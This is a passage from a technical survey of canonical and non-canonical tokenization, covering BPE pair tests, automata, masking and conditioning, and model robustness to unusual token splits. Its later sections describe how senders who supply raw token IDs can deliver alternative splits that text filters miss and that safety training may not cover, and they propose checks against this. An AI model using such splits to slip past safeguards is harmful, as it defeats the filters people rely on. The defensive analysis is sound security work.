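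Hayase and colleagues measured the average number of tokens a model must process to compute the probability of the first 100 characters of a text, across 10,000 passages. The last row is for the exact version of the method that Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues approximate.

| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Plain BPE, without correction | 23.51 |
| ByteSampler | 24.24 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing earlier results | 25.61 |
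| Phan and colleagues, as first published | 72.99 |
| Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, exact version | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |

ByteSampler adds only 0.72 tokens per passage, but a program that generates one byte at a time incurs this overhead at every byte. At 4.5 characters per token, that is roughly three extra tokens of computation for each token of English. Phan and colleagues also report that their version uses considerable memory.

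The interface barely changes prediction quality. On English text, ByteSampler's predictions took 0.81 bits per character, compared with 0.80 when the same model predicted whole tokens. On Chinese text, another model took 3.23 bits per character with ByteSampler and 3.29 with whole tokens. Predicting the next character without the correction took 6.53 bits in English and 5.16 in Chinese.

Phan and colleagues also tested byte-level prediction on a benchmark in which a model fills a gap in a Python program and the prompt often stops in the middle of a token. CodeLlama-7B filled 84.3 percent of the gaps correctly in at least one of ten attempts, up from 66.5 percent with token-level prediction. Token healing achieved most of this gain with less computation, reaching 83.8 percent. On general benchmarks, byte-level and token-level scores were mostly within a point of each other, with a few larger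 drops. CodeLlama-7B, for example, fell from 32.3 to 28.7 percent on HumanEval.

A common byte vocabulary also makes it possible to combine models that use different tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, and the combination beat the best of the three on five of seven benchmarks.

### Small edits and left-to-right generation

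Blocks and prefix-free vocabularies give shorter sequences than single bytes, but the schemes also differ in how far a small edit spreads through the tokens. The table shows how inserting an a at the front of the string aabbabaa changes its tokens. An asterisk again marks a tail.

| Scheme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | a a b b a b a a | a a a b b a b a a |
| Prefix-free: aa, ab, b | aa b b ab aa | aa ab b ab aa |
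| Blocks of two | aa bb ab aa | aa ab ba ba a* |
| Numbering with three tokens | 3 1 3 3 1 | 1 3 2 2 1 2 |
| BPE (a, b, ab) behind a byte interface | a ab b ab a a | a a ab b ab a a |

Inserting a byte into a single-byte tokenization adds one token and leaves the rest unchanged. With the prefix-free vocabulary, the boundaries line up again at the first b after the insertion, because every b ends a token. Other prefix-free vocabularies may take longer. With blocks, every later boundary moves by one byte and the boundaries never line up again, though replacing one byte with another changes only one block. With numbering, an edit near the start affects nearly everything after it, and adding one letter at the end can rewrite the whole sequence: ab is 1 1, aba is 2 3 and abaa is 1 3 1.

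Numbering is therefore unusable for a model that writes from left to right. If the first token is 2, the text may be "b" or may start with "a", depending on how many tokens follow. A chatbot could not display anything until the model had finished its answer.

Blocks and prefix-free vocabularies let text appear token by token, but a prompt's tokens can change when text is added to it. For example, the prompt ba becomes b, a*, where the tail a* marks the end of the text. If the model continues with b, the string becomes bab, whose tokens are b, ab, so the new sequence doesn't begin with the prompt's tokens. The software therefore has to remove the tail and restrict the model's next token to those that start with a. This is a simple case of the cover calculation, with only one possible position for the last boundary. A program that stores a conversation as text has to do the same wherever it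 adds to the end. Single bytes avoid this problem because the tokens of two joined strings are always the tokens of the first followed by those of the second.

A byte interface shares this advantage, but it generates slowly. Hayase and colleagues suggest using the byte-level calculation only at the end of the prompt, then letting the model continue with ordinary tokens. This avoids most of the overhead, but the model can then generate non-canonical sequences again. Such sequences can also enter through any server that accepts token IDs directly, because those IDs bypass the interface.

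## Schemes that permit only canonical token sequences

Forbidding every non-canonical sequence makes a BPE tokenizer strictly bijective without changing its vocabulary. The model keeps its long tokens, but the software must compute which tokens are allowed next at every step of generation.

The round-trip check works for a complete sequence, but it is slow if used naively during generation. The software would have to append each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens to the text and re-encode everything each time.

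### Testing neighboring pairs

Vieira, Liu and colleagues found a test that needs much less computation. They prove that a BPE sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighboring tokens is canonical on its own, a property that ByteSampler also uses. The theorem assumes that encoding the text of any single token produces that same token. Tokens that fail this condition never appear in the encoder's output, so a designer can remove them without changing how any text is encoded.

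The proof compares two runs of the encoder, one on the whole text and one on the text of a single pair. In both runs, the encoder always performs the earliest available merge in the merge list, starting with the leftmost place it applies.

1. As long as no merge crosses a boundary between tokens, the merges inside a pair happen in the same order in both runs, because merges elsewhere don't touch the pair's bytes.
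2. Suppose every pair is canonical but the whole sequence is not. Some merge in the run on the whole text must then cross a boundary, because otherwise the bytes of each token would simply merge into that token. The first such merge had priority over every other merge available in the text, including those inside the pair around that boundary. The encoder would therefore also perform it on the pair alone, so the pair is not canonical, which is a contradiction.
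3. Suppose the whole sequence is canonical but some pair is not. Encoding that pair alone then involves a merge across its boundary. The run on the whole text reaches the same state inside the pair, where the same merge has priority, so it would cross the boundary there too. This is again a contradiction.

Testing a pair does not require running the encoder. A merge across the boundary must join a piece at the right edge of the left token to a piece at the left edge of the right token. It happens only if it comes before the merges that would otherwise use up those two pieces. The table applies this test to the toy merge list, whose six merges are e + s, es + t, l + o, lo + w, n + e and ne + w.

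| Pair | Possible merge across the boundary | Competing merge | Canonical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, est | n + e (fifth) | e + s (first) takes the e | Yes |
| ne, s | e + s (first) | n + e (fifth) comes too late | No |
| ne, w | ne + w (sixth) | None | No |
| low, est | None | None | Yes |

When the same merge could apply at two overlapping positions, the encoder applies the leftmost one. For example, if the only merge is a + a, the encoder joins the first two letters of "aaa", so "aa", "a" is canonical and "a", "aa" is not. The work needed to check each pair of adjacent tokens depends on how the encoder builds those two tokens, not on the length of the text.

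### Why a bad start stays bad

Every prefix of a canonical BPE sequence is also canonical, because all of its adjacent pairs are canonical. Once a sequence contains a non-canonical pair, no later token can make the sequence canonical. Software only has to test each new token against the one before it. Generation also never reaches a dead end, because every permitted prefix is the complete encoding of some text and the model can stop there.

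Chatzi and colleagues prove independently that a token sequence with a non-canonical start stays non-canonical however it continues, in Unigram and WordPiece as well as BPE. In Unigram, a start is non-canonical because another split of the same text has a higher probability, and that split remains more probable after both are multiplied by the probability of the same next token. In WordPiece, a non-canonical start contains a token shorter than the longest match, and the longer match remains available whatever text follows. This plausibly explains an earlier finding that longer outputs are more often non-canonical, since a single wrong token makes the whole output non-canonical.

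Vieira, Liu and colleagues remark in an appendix that beginnings of canonical sequences need not be canonical in longest-match tokenizers. The WordPiece proof, which is short enough to check by hand, contradicts this. The pair test works for BPE but not for longest-match tokenizers, where a sequence can be non-canonical even if every adjacent pair in it is canonical. With a vocabulary of "a", "b", "c" and "abc", the pairs "a", "b" and "b", "c" are both canonical because neither ab nor bc is a token, yet the encoder turns the string abc into the single token "abc". BPE would build "abc" in two merges, and the first would already make one of the pairs non-canonical. A test for a longest-match tokenizer therefore has to look back over as many bytes as the longest token contains.

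The original WordPiece also needs a change before a canonical-only rule can work. In the algorithm of *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020), a word becomes the unknown token if matching fails partway through. With the tokens "a", "ab" and "bc", the algorithm matches "ab" in the string "abc" and then has no token for "c", although "a", "bc" would have spelled the string. A canonical-only rule would forbid "a", "bc", leaving no sequence that decodes to "abc". Adding a token for every byte to the vocabulary prevents this.

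### Automata for canonical sequences

Geng and colleagues left open whether the canonical sequences of a BPE tokenizer form a regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognize. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once, from left to right. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe, 2024) shows how to build one that recognizes these sequences, so they do form a regular language.

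The construction starts from an automaton that reads single letters and modifies it once for each merge u + v. Wherever the automaton can read u and then v, the construction adds a shortcut that reads the token uv. It also redirects the arrow for u to a copy of the state that arrow used to lead to. The copy has no arrow for v, so the automaton can no longer read v after u. For a tokenizer with the single merge a + b, the resulting automaton has two states.

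| State | Reads a | Reads b | Reads ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Go to 2 | Stay in 1 | Stay in 1 |
| 2 (after a) | Stay in 2 | Not permitted | Go to 1 |

This construction mechanically finds the rule that "b" may not directly follow "a". Berglund and colleagues suggest using such automata to search tokenized text for patterns, compare merge lists and validate tokenizations. Their construction requires any piece longer than one symbol in a merge to come from an earlier merge. Vieira, Liu and colleagues point out that GPT-2's merge list meets this condition but Llama's does not. The pair test works without this condition.

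The pair test also defines an automaton, with one state per token and an arrow for every canonical pair. For GPT-2, it would have about 50,000 states and nearly 2.5 billion arrows, because the merge list rules out so few pairs. Vieira, Liu and colleagues therefore test pairs as they arise instead of building the automaton.

An explicit automaton is more useful when a model's output must also follow a pattern, such as a date format. Programs that enforce patterns usually accept any token sequence that spells a matching text. With the tokens "a", "b", "ab" and "aba", they would accept "ab", "a", "ab" for the string abaab, although a longest-match encoder returns "aba", "ab". Cognetta and Okazaki build a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads, to convert characters into canonical tokens. Combining it with the pattern's automaton produces an automaton that accepts only canonical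 sequences whose text fits the pattern. For BPE, they prove that this construction takes polynomial time in the sizes of the pattern and the vocabulary.

### Where chunks break the pair test

Real tokenizers split text into chunks before merging, which the pair test does not account for. GPT-2's vocabulary has one token for a single line break (ID 198) and another for two (ID 628), and Vieira, Liu and colleagues show that which of these the encoder produces depends on the text that follows.

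| Text | Canonical IDs |
|---|---|
| "Hi," and two line breaks | 17250, 11, 628 |
| "Hi,", two line breaks and "I" | 17250, 11, 198, 198, 40 |

When a word follows, GPT-2's rule puts the two line breaks into separate chunks. No merge can join them, so the pair 198, 198 is canonical there. The sequence 17250, 11, 198, 198 is non-canonical by itself, but it becomes the start of a canonical sequence once the next token adds the word.

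Software that ran the full round-trip check after every token would never let the model write the second text. It would reject the second 198, because the text so far encodes to 628. After 628 it would reject "I", because the longer text encodes to 198, 198 and "I". The pair test alone would let the model write the text, but as 628 followed by "I", a sequence that the encoder never produces and that was absent from the model's training data.

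Chatzi and colleagues extend their theorem to chunking rules under which every prefix of a chunk is itself a single chunk, and they mention whitespace and English contractions as exceptions. Their proof also requires new text to either extend the last chunk or start a new one. In the example, the "I" instead splits the chunk before it.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues work around the problem with a list of exceptions. They ran the pair test on a corpus of canonical sequences and always permit the few pairs it wrongly rejected. When estimating probabilities, wrongly permitting a pair is safer than wrongly rejecting one, because rejecting a canonical pair would give real texts zero probability. But if the pair 198, 198 is permitted everywhere, "Hi," followed by two line breaks has two permitted sequences, so the scheme is no longer strictly bijective. A complete solution, which they leave for future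 work, would combine a transducer for the chunking rule with one for BPE. Chunking rules can be inconsistent. For example, GPT-2's rule splits off the possessive in "OpenAI's system" but not in "OpenAI Inc.'s system", where it groups the apostrophe with the period.

### Ways to enforce the rule

The model from the earlier examples is small enough to compare the methods exactly. It always gives "ab" a probability of 0.4 and gives "a", "b" and stopping 0.2 each. Let Z be the probability that its output is canonical, and let x and y be this probability in states 1 and 2 of the automaton.

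- x = 0.2 + 0.6x + 0.2y
- y = 0.2 + 0.4x + 0.2y

The solution is x = 5/6 and y = 2/3. The model starts in state 1, so Z = 5/6.

Rejection sampling generates complete outputs until one is canonical, which takes 1/Z attempts on average, here 1.2. It divides the probability of every canonical sequence by Z and leaves their ratios unchanged. The result is the model's distribution conditioned on the output being canonical, which Vieira, Liu and colleagues call the global model. When Z is small, the method discards most of the outputs it generates.

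Masking enforces the rule at each step by setting the probability of every token that would form a non-canonical pair to zero and rescaling the rest. For example, if "b" has probability 0.2 after the token "a" and is the only token ruled out, masking removes it and divides the other probabilities by 0.8. Vieira, Liu and colleagues call this the local model. It takes little computation but distorts the probabilities.

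| String | Canonical sequence | Original | Conditioned | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| b | b | 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| aa | a a | 0.008 | 0.0096 | 0.0125 |
| ab | ab | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.08 |

The original and conditioned models each give a and b equal probability, but masking makes a more probable. Masking moves the probability of "a", "b" to other continuations of the token "a", and none of it to the token "ab", which spells the same text. The same thing can happen in the middle of a word. With the toy vocabulary, a model that has generated "ne" can still generate "need", but the mask rules out "nest" and "new".

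Reweighting can correct the distortion. The software draws many outputs from the masked model and weights each one by the product of the permitted probabilities at all its steps. In the example, b has a weight of 1, a has 0.8 and aa has 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Choosing among the outputs in proportion to their weights approximates the conditioned model, more closely as the number of outputs grows. The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of Z.

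All of these methods work on a finished model. Vieira, Liu and colleagues also build the mask into the model's output layer and then train the model further, an approach they call canonicality by construction. Because the mask rules out non-canonical sequences, the model doesn't have to learn to avoid them and can use its parameters to learn other features of text.

### The guarantee and its limit

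Conditioning always brings the model closer to the true distribution of token sequences. Distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode real text using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Vieira, Liu and colleagues prove that conditioning reduces this divergence by exactly −log₂ Z. The tokenizer produces only canonical sequences, and conditioning divides the probability of each by Z, so every text takes −log₂ Z fewer bits to encode.

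The saving per text is 0.26 bits when Z = 5/6, 1 bit when Z = 1/2, and 3.3 bits when Z = 1/10, regardless of the text's length.

Masking can't increase the divergence either, but the number of bits it saves depends on the text. In the example, it saves log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits at every step after a token "a", which comes to 0.64 bits for "aa" and none for "b". Masking can therefore save more or less than conditioning.

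Both guarantees concern token sequences. Chatzi and colleagues point out that nothing similar follows for strings, because the original model can also produce a string through its non-canonical sequences. For example, the string abab has probability 0.0387 under the original model, summed over its four sequences. Conditioning lowers this to 0.032 / Z = 0.0384, and masking lowers it to 0.032. Longer repetitions of ab lose more. Conditioning shares the probability of all non-canonical sequences among all canonical ones, rather than returning each string's share to that string.

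### How much it improves prediction

Vieira, Liu and colleagues measured log-loss, the average number of bits it takes to encode a test string, where lower is better. They used 3,761 strings from the Penn Treebank, which average about 22 words, and 4,358 strings from WikiText, which average about 54.

| Model | Treebank: original | Masked | Conditioned | WikiText: original | Masked | Conditioned |
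|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 195.1 | 194.5 | 193.1 | 334.1 | 333.2 | 332.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 189.4 | 188.9 | 188.2 | 320.8 | 319.1 | 319.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 171.2 | 171.1 | 169.7 | 286.7 | 284.4 | 285.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 165.0 | 165.0 | 164.2 | 264.6 | 262.0 | 263.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

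No method saves more than about 1 percent. Masking makes no visible difference for the two larger Llama models on the Treebank, but it beats conditioning for five of the six models on WikiText.

Non-canonical outputs are common even though the savings are small. Conditioning saves −log₂ Z bits, so the table implies that Z is between about 0.25 and 0.55. When these models write freely from an empty prompt, a large share of their outputs therefore contain at least one non-canonical pair, and rejection sampling would need two to four attempts per output. For the Llama models, Z levels off after about 256 tokens. For GPT-2, it keeps falling with length, so Vieira, Liu and colleagues limited outputs to 1,024 tokens. GPT-2's saving would be larger without that limit.

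Conditioning solves little of the problem for some strings, such as the opening of one WikiText article. GPT-2 gives the canonical sequence at most 2.7 percent of this string's total probability, and at least three other sequences are more probable. Summing over all the sequences would therefore save more than five bits, whereas conditioning saves at most two.

Further training with the built-in mask adds almost nothing. Vieira, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small and medium on each collection, with and without the mask, and included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The table gives log-loss with the weakest penalty.

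| Model and collection | Before training | Trained without mask | Trained with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Treebank | 201.4 | 143.7 | 143.6 |
| Medium, Treebank | 195.0 | 128.6 | 128.3 |
| Small, WikiText | 369.2 | 331.7 | 331.7 |
| Medium, WikiText | 334.1 | 293.9 | 293.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the training itself. Vieira, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained with the mask from the start might benefit more, but they lacked the computing power to try it. On present evidence, better prediction is a weak reason to adopt a canonical-only rule. Practical benefits, such as identical outputs costing the same, are stronger reasons.

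### Canonical generation

Chatzi and colleagues started from the pricing problem and arrived at masking, which they call canonical generation. Their algorithm samples from the masked distribution without computing the mask for the whole vocabulary.

1. For each token t, take the logarithm of its probability d(t) and add a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.
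2. Rank the tokens by the result.
3. Go down the ranking and output the first token that keeps the sequence canonical.

If E is an exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of 1, then −log E has the Gumbel distribution. The score log d(t) − log E equals −log(E/d(t)), so the token with the highest score is the one with the shortest time E/d(t). When the waiting times are independent, each token has the shortest time with probability proportional to d(t). Excluding some tokens doesn't change the times of the others, so the highest-ranked permitted token is a sample from the masked and rescaled distribution, as the method requires.

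The expected number of tests is below 1/q, where q is the total probability of the permitted tokens. The expected number is usually close to one, because models put most of their probability on canonical continuations. In the three-token example after "a", q is 0.8 and the average is 1.2 tests, because the forbidden "b" comes first one time in five and the next choice is always permitted.

If the top-ranked token is permitted, ordinary sampling with the same random numbers would choose it too, so the two methods produce identical outputs until ordinary sampling takes a non-canonical token. Chatzi and colleagues therefore made their comparison more sensitive by selecting only outputs that had become non-canonical, going back to the token where this happened, and generating ten continuations with each method. The table shows the scores for German (higher is better).

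| Task and measure | Llama 8B: ordinary | Canonical | Qwen 7B: ordinary | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (quality score) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spell-checking (closeness to the correct text) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing (similarity of meaning) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Math problems (share correct) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Generation took 0.018 to 0.020 seconds per token with the ordinary method and 0.018 to 0.023 with the canonical one. Chatzi and colleagues describe the quality as comparable. The differences in the table are mostly within the margins of error, but nearly all are in the same direction. The largest loss was in Portuguese spell-checking, where Llama's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72, well beyond the margin of error. The likely cause is the distortion that masking introduces. After the model generates an unusual first piece of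 a word, the mask can force it to finish a different word.

The loss is much smaller across all outputs, because the methods differ only where ordinary generation produces a non-canonical token sequence. This happened in 6 percent of Llama's German translations. It happened in 44 percent of Qwen's Turkish translations, so the mask took effect far more often, but the quality score fell only from 0.61 to 0.60.

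### A different encoder, a different canonical sequence

The canonical sequence depends on the encoder as well as the vocabulary, so a provider could keep a model's vocabulary but split text by a different rule. Sawada and Goyal consider this for security, because a published merge list can reveal information about the tokenizer's training data. They encoded prompts without the merge list and gave them to Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, a model trained with ordinary BPE, without restricting its output.

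| Test | Merge list | Longest match | Fewest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 0.656 | 0.705 | 0.678 |
| German to English | 0.502 | 0.495 | 0.494 |
| Czech to English | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Similarity to human text | 0.904 | 0.985 | 0.927 |

The model answered questions about as well or better but translated somewhat worse, especially from Czech. It is unclear why an unfamiliar encoding would improve the answers, and the gains may not carry over to other models, since only one was tested. Damaging the merge list had clearer effects. When Sawada and Goyal shuffled the merges at random, similarity to human text fell from 0.904 to 0.245.

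Both alternatives are exact and deterministic, so either could support a canonical-only rule. But the provider would have to enforce the same rule on prompts and outputs, and the mask would steer the model away from the splits it learned in training. A provider that switched to the longest match would also lose the pair test.

### Robustness to noisy text

Vieira, Liu and colleagues warn that the constraint might make models less robust to rare, noisy or adversarial input, but they did not test how much this matters. The model can still produce every string, but with only one token sequence for each. A common word loses little probability, because its canonical sequence usually has most of it. For a rare name or an unconventional spelling, the model may spread its probability over several splits, and the constraint discards all but the canonical one.

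The pairs that the models most often got wrong suggest that some of the discarded splits are sensible. GPT-2 frequently generated " normal" + "ized", " inspect" + "or", " polite" + "ly" and " cancel" + "ed", which divide the words between stem and ending. Other pairs, such as "ri" + "eros", follow no obvious pattern.

The closest available test is the spell-checking task, in which Chatzi and colleagues randomly replaced about one in ten lowercase letters of the input. Apart from the Portuguese results, canonical generation lowered the scores by at most 0.02. But both methods received the noisy input as the same canonical tokens, so the experiment measures only the mask's effect on the model's output. Because the mask doesn't affect the input, a prompt that arrives as token IDs needs a separate check.

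## Same bytes, different tokens: what uniqueness prevents

A sender who supplies token IDs can choose any token sequence that decodes to the same bytes. The decoded text is the same for a person or a text filter, but the model receives different tokens. Allowing only one token sequence per string prevents this. The benefit depends on how models respond to unfamiliar sequences and on who can send them.

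### How well models read unfamiliar splits

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues gave three models the same questions in canonical tokens, in random splits and in single characters. The models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further on examples of instructions and good responses. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 with multiple-choice questions and 9 with free-form answers.

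To make a random split, their program divides each canonical token into smaller tokens, with every possible division equally likely. It does this by counting the ways to split the rest of the token after each possible first piece. GPT-2's token "aaaa", which has eight possible divisions, shows how the counts become probabilities.

| First piece | Ways to split the rest | Probability |
|---|---|---|
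| a | 4 | 4/8 |
| aa | 2 | 2/8 |
| aaa | 1 | 1/8 |
| aaaa | 1 (nothing is left) | 1/8 |

The program then treats the rest the same way, and each of the eight sequences has probability 1/8. It keeps every boundary between canonical tokens, so with the toy vocabulary it could turn "nest" into "n", "es", "t" but not into "ne", "s", "t".

The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

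| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order when they receive canonical tokens. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more robust, though three models is a small sample. They also varied how finely they split the text, and scores generally fell as the sequences became longer.

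The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives scores, first with canonical tokens and then with single characters, for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), GSM8K (school math problems) and DROP (questions about a passage).

| Benchmark | Qwen | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86.4 → 83.8 | 76.2 → 53.8 | 77.0 → 32.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.3 → 78.8 | 82.0 → 66.0 | 73.9 → 38.1 |
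| DROP | 88.2 → 88.2 | 88.8 → 83.8 | 77.0 → 69.4 |

On multiple-choice tests, the share of its normal score that a model keeps also overstates how much it still understands. OLMo's 32.4 on ARC-Challenge is 42 percent of its normal score, but guessing among the four options would score about 25. Above that baseline, OLMo kept only 7.4 of 52 points, or 14 percent.

#### Languages other than English

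Nearly all of these tests were in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran six benchmarks in 27 languages. They drew their random splits from all the token sequences that decode to the prompt, including those that move boundaries between canonical tokens. The table shows the average loss relative to canonical tokens.

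| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss with random splits is about twice the 12.3 percent that Zheng and colleagues measured. The two experiments used different benchmarks and splitting methods, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi also compared languages within one benchmark, where English scores fell less than those of most other languages as the splits became finer.

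To test whether longer prompts caused the loss, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark using only sequences within 5 percent of the canonical length. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the token boundaries matters apart from length. Larger models did somewhat better. On math problems, the loss fell from 21.1 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 16.2 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one.

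Zheng and colleagues found that free-form answers held up better than multiple-choice ones, while Ghosh and Jyothi found free-form answers more sensitive. The models Zheng and colleagues tested replied in canonical tokens however the prompt was tokenized, so after a few words they had some normally tokenized text to build on.

The main comparison leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, because Qwen's encoder already splits them almost into single characters, which leaves few alternative token sequences for the same text. A vocabulary that serves a language badly is therefore close to bijective for that language, with the usual increase in sequence length.

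A model that understands such input may still respond to it unsafely. Ghosh and Jyothi cite research, so far only in English, which found that safety training can fail to carry over to this kind of input.

#### Splits that improve the answer

Some tasks depend on the letters or digits inside a token, and splitting the text differently can make those characters easier to use. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the text into single characters for the first three and regrouped the digits for the fourth.

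| Task | Canonical | Other split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words for an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

Llama's left-to-right grouping turns 8492079913 into "849", "207", "991", "3". Grouping from the right gives "8", "492", "079", "913", so the tokens hold the billions, millions, thousands and units. This nearly doubled the score without any training.

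A rule that permits only canonical sequences would stop users from choosing such splits, but a provider could keep the gains by building right-to-left grouping into the encoder. Every number would still have exactly one sequence.

#### Why models can read these sequences at all

Instruction tuning produces most of this robustness. Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into single-character tokens to base models, which have learned only to continue text. The replies were near-gibberish, with at most 32 percent of their words appearing in a list of 10,000 common English words. They then tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways. When a template separated the instruction from the response, 79 percent of the words were on the list, compared with only 7 percent when the response followed the instruction directly.

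Two further tests suggest why. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could both repeat a word split into single characters with over 90 percent accuracy. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into characters, they picked out the misspelled one 48 and 56 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Both versions apparently recognize the word and treat the split as a typing error. A base model continues the text in the same style, including the errors, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently to any instruction.

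### Who chooses the tokens

Suppose a service accepts only text and runs the encoder itself. The sender chooses only the string s, and the model receives τ(s), which is canonical by definition. The sequence "ne", "s", "t" can't reach the model this way, because no string encodes to it.

This argument requires only a deterministic encoder. The encoder need not be exact, since one that lowercases its input still gives each string a single sequence. Unigram with sampling does not qualify, because the model may receive any of a string's possible splits, even though the sender can't choose which. For a text-only service, ordinary BPE therefore protects against this manipulation as well as a strictly bijective tokenizer would.

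A model can still receive non-canonical sequences in two ways. One is truncation after encoding. vLLM, a program for running language models, has an option that keeps only the first or last N tokens of a prompt. In the GPT-2 example of "Hi,", two line breaks and "I", each line break is a separate token. If truncation removes the "I", those two tokens remain, although the encoder would now use a single token for both line breaks. Re-encoding the shortened text fixes this.

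The other is the model's own output, which often contains non-canonical sequences. If a server keeps the generated token IDs for the next turn, it feeds these sequences back to the model, even if users can send only text.

#### The round-trip check as an input rule

A service that accepts token IDs can restore the guarantee by running the round-trip check on each sequence it receives. Only canonical sequences pass, so the sender again has one valid sequence per string. The check runs the decoder and the encoder once each and doesn't require access to the model.

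Instead of rejecting a sequence t that fails, the service could replace it with φ(t), the canonical sequence for the same bytes. This also removes the sender's choice of tokenization, but it can mislead honest callers. A training program that requests the probability of each token needs probabilities for the tokens it sent, and a silent replacement would give it probabilities for different ones. An error message is safer for such callers.

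Honest callers may fail the check too. To avoid retokenization drift, a training program sends back the exact IDs that the model generated, and some of those sequences are non-canonical. The service can prevent this by generating only canonical sequences, or it can store its own output and check only sequences that come from outside.

### What serving software accepts now

Several programs for running models accept token IDs directly. vLLM's completions interface takes a prompt as text or as a list of non-negative IDs, and Modular's serving framework offers the same choice. SGLang accepts text, IDs or embeddings, the vectors a model normally looks up for each token. The llama.cpp change *server : allow json array in prompt or content for direct token input* lets a single prompt mix strings and IDs. Its stated purpose is to let the calling software insert special tokens itself, so that the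 server doesn't have to look for them in the text.

Before a prompt reaches the model, vLLM checks that it is neither empty nor too long and that its highest token ID is within the vocabulary. It does not decode the IDs and encode them again. Qwen3 models have vocabulary entries that their tokenizer lacks, and some other models lack entries that their tokenizer has, so vLLM uses the higher of the two limits. An ID can therefore pass even if no text encodes to it. Decoding and re-encoding the prompt would also catch this.

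vLLM also has an interface that takes only IDs, and its request format rejects nothing except empty lists and negative numbers. An operator can use it to prepare prompts on one server and generate answers on another. All the IDs then come from the operator's own encoder and need no check, provided that outsiders can't reach the second server.

Chat interfaces usually accept text rather than token IDs. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the caller sends messages and the server puts them into the chat template. The server can also return the finished prompt and its token IDs, so an operator can see exactly what the model received.

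OpenAI's hosted service has been moving the same way. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes an interface that accepts a string or an array of tokens, but it names only three older models. OpenAI has labeled this interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it, and *Deprecations* set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. Token-ID input therefore mainly concerns people who run open models and choose which interfaces to expose.

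vLLM's completions interface also accepts embeddings, which no check on tokens can cover. A sender can supply vectors that match no token in the vocabulary, so there is nothing to decode. This is true even of a model with a strictly bijective tokenizer, so a service that relies on uniqueness has to refuse embeddings.

### Seams between segments

A chat prompt combines special tokens and fixed text from the template with text from users, tools and the model's earlier answers. Software may encode these segments separately and join the resulting tokens. The joined sequence can then be non-canonical even when each segment is canonical.

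In the toy vocabulary, "ne" encodes to the single token "ne", and "st" encodes to "s", "t". Joining these tokens gives "ne", "s", "t", but the encoder returns "n", "est" for the whole word "nest". Llama 3.1 has the same problem with digits. If one segment ends in 12 and the next begins with 345, encoding them separately gives "12", "345", but encoding 12345 as one string gives "123", "45".

A round-trip check on the whole prompt would reject these sequences even though nobody has tampered with them, so the service should check each segment instead. Suppose a prompt has the form g₀ u₁ g₁ u₂ g₂, where each g is part of the template and each u is an outside message. The service accepts the prompt if two conditions hold.

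1. Every g is identical to the service's own token sequence for that part of the template.
2. Every u passes the round-trip check by itself, so τ(κ(u)) = u.

Each list of messages then has exactly one permitted token sequence. The same joined text can still have more than one, because different lists can produce it. For example, the lists ["ne", "st"] and ["n", "est"] both spell "nest" but have different tokens.

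The service also has to decide where the segments begin and end. If the sender could set these boundaries, the check would be worthless, because almost every token is canonical on its own. A sender could declare "ne", "s" and "t" as three segments, and all three would pass. An interface that accepts a list of strings but not token IDs has the same weakness if it encodes each string separately. The text-only argument therefore depends on each message reaching the encoder as one string.

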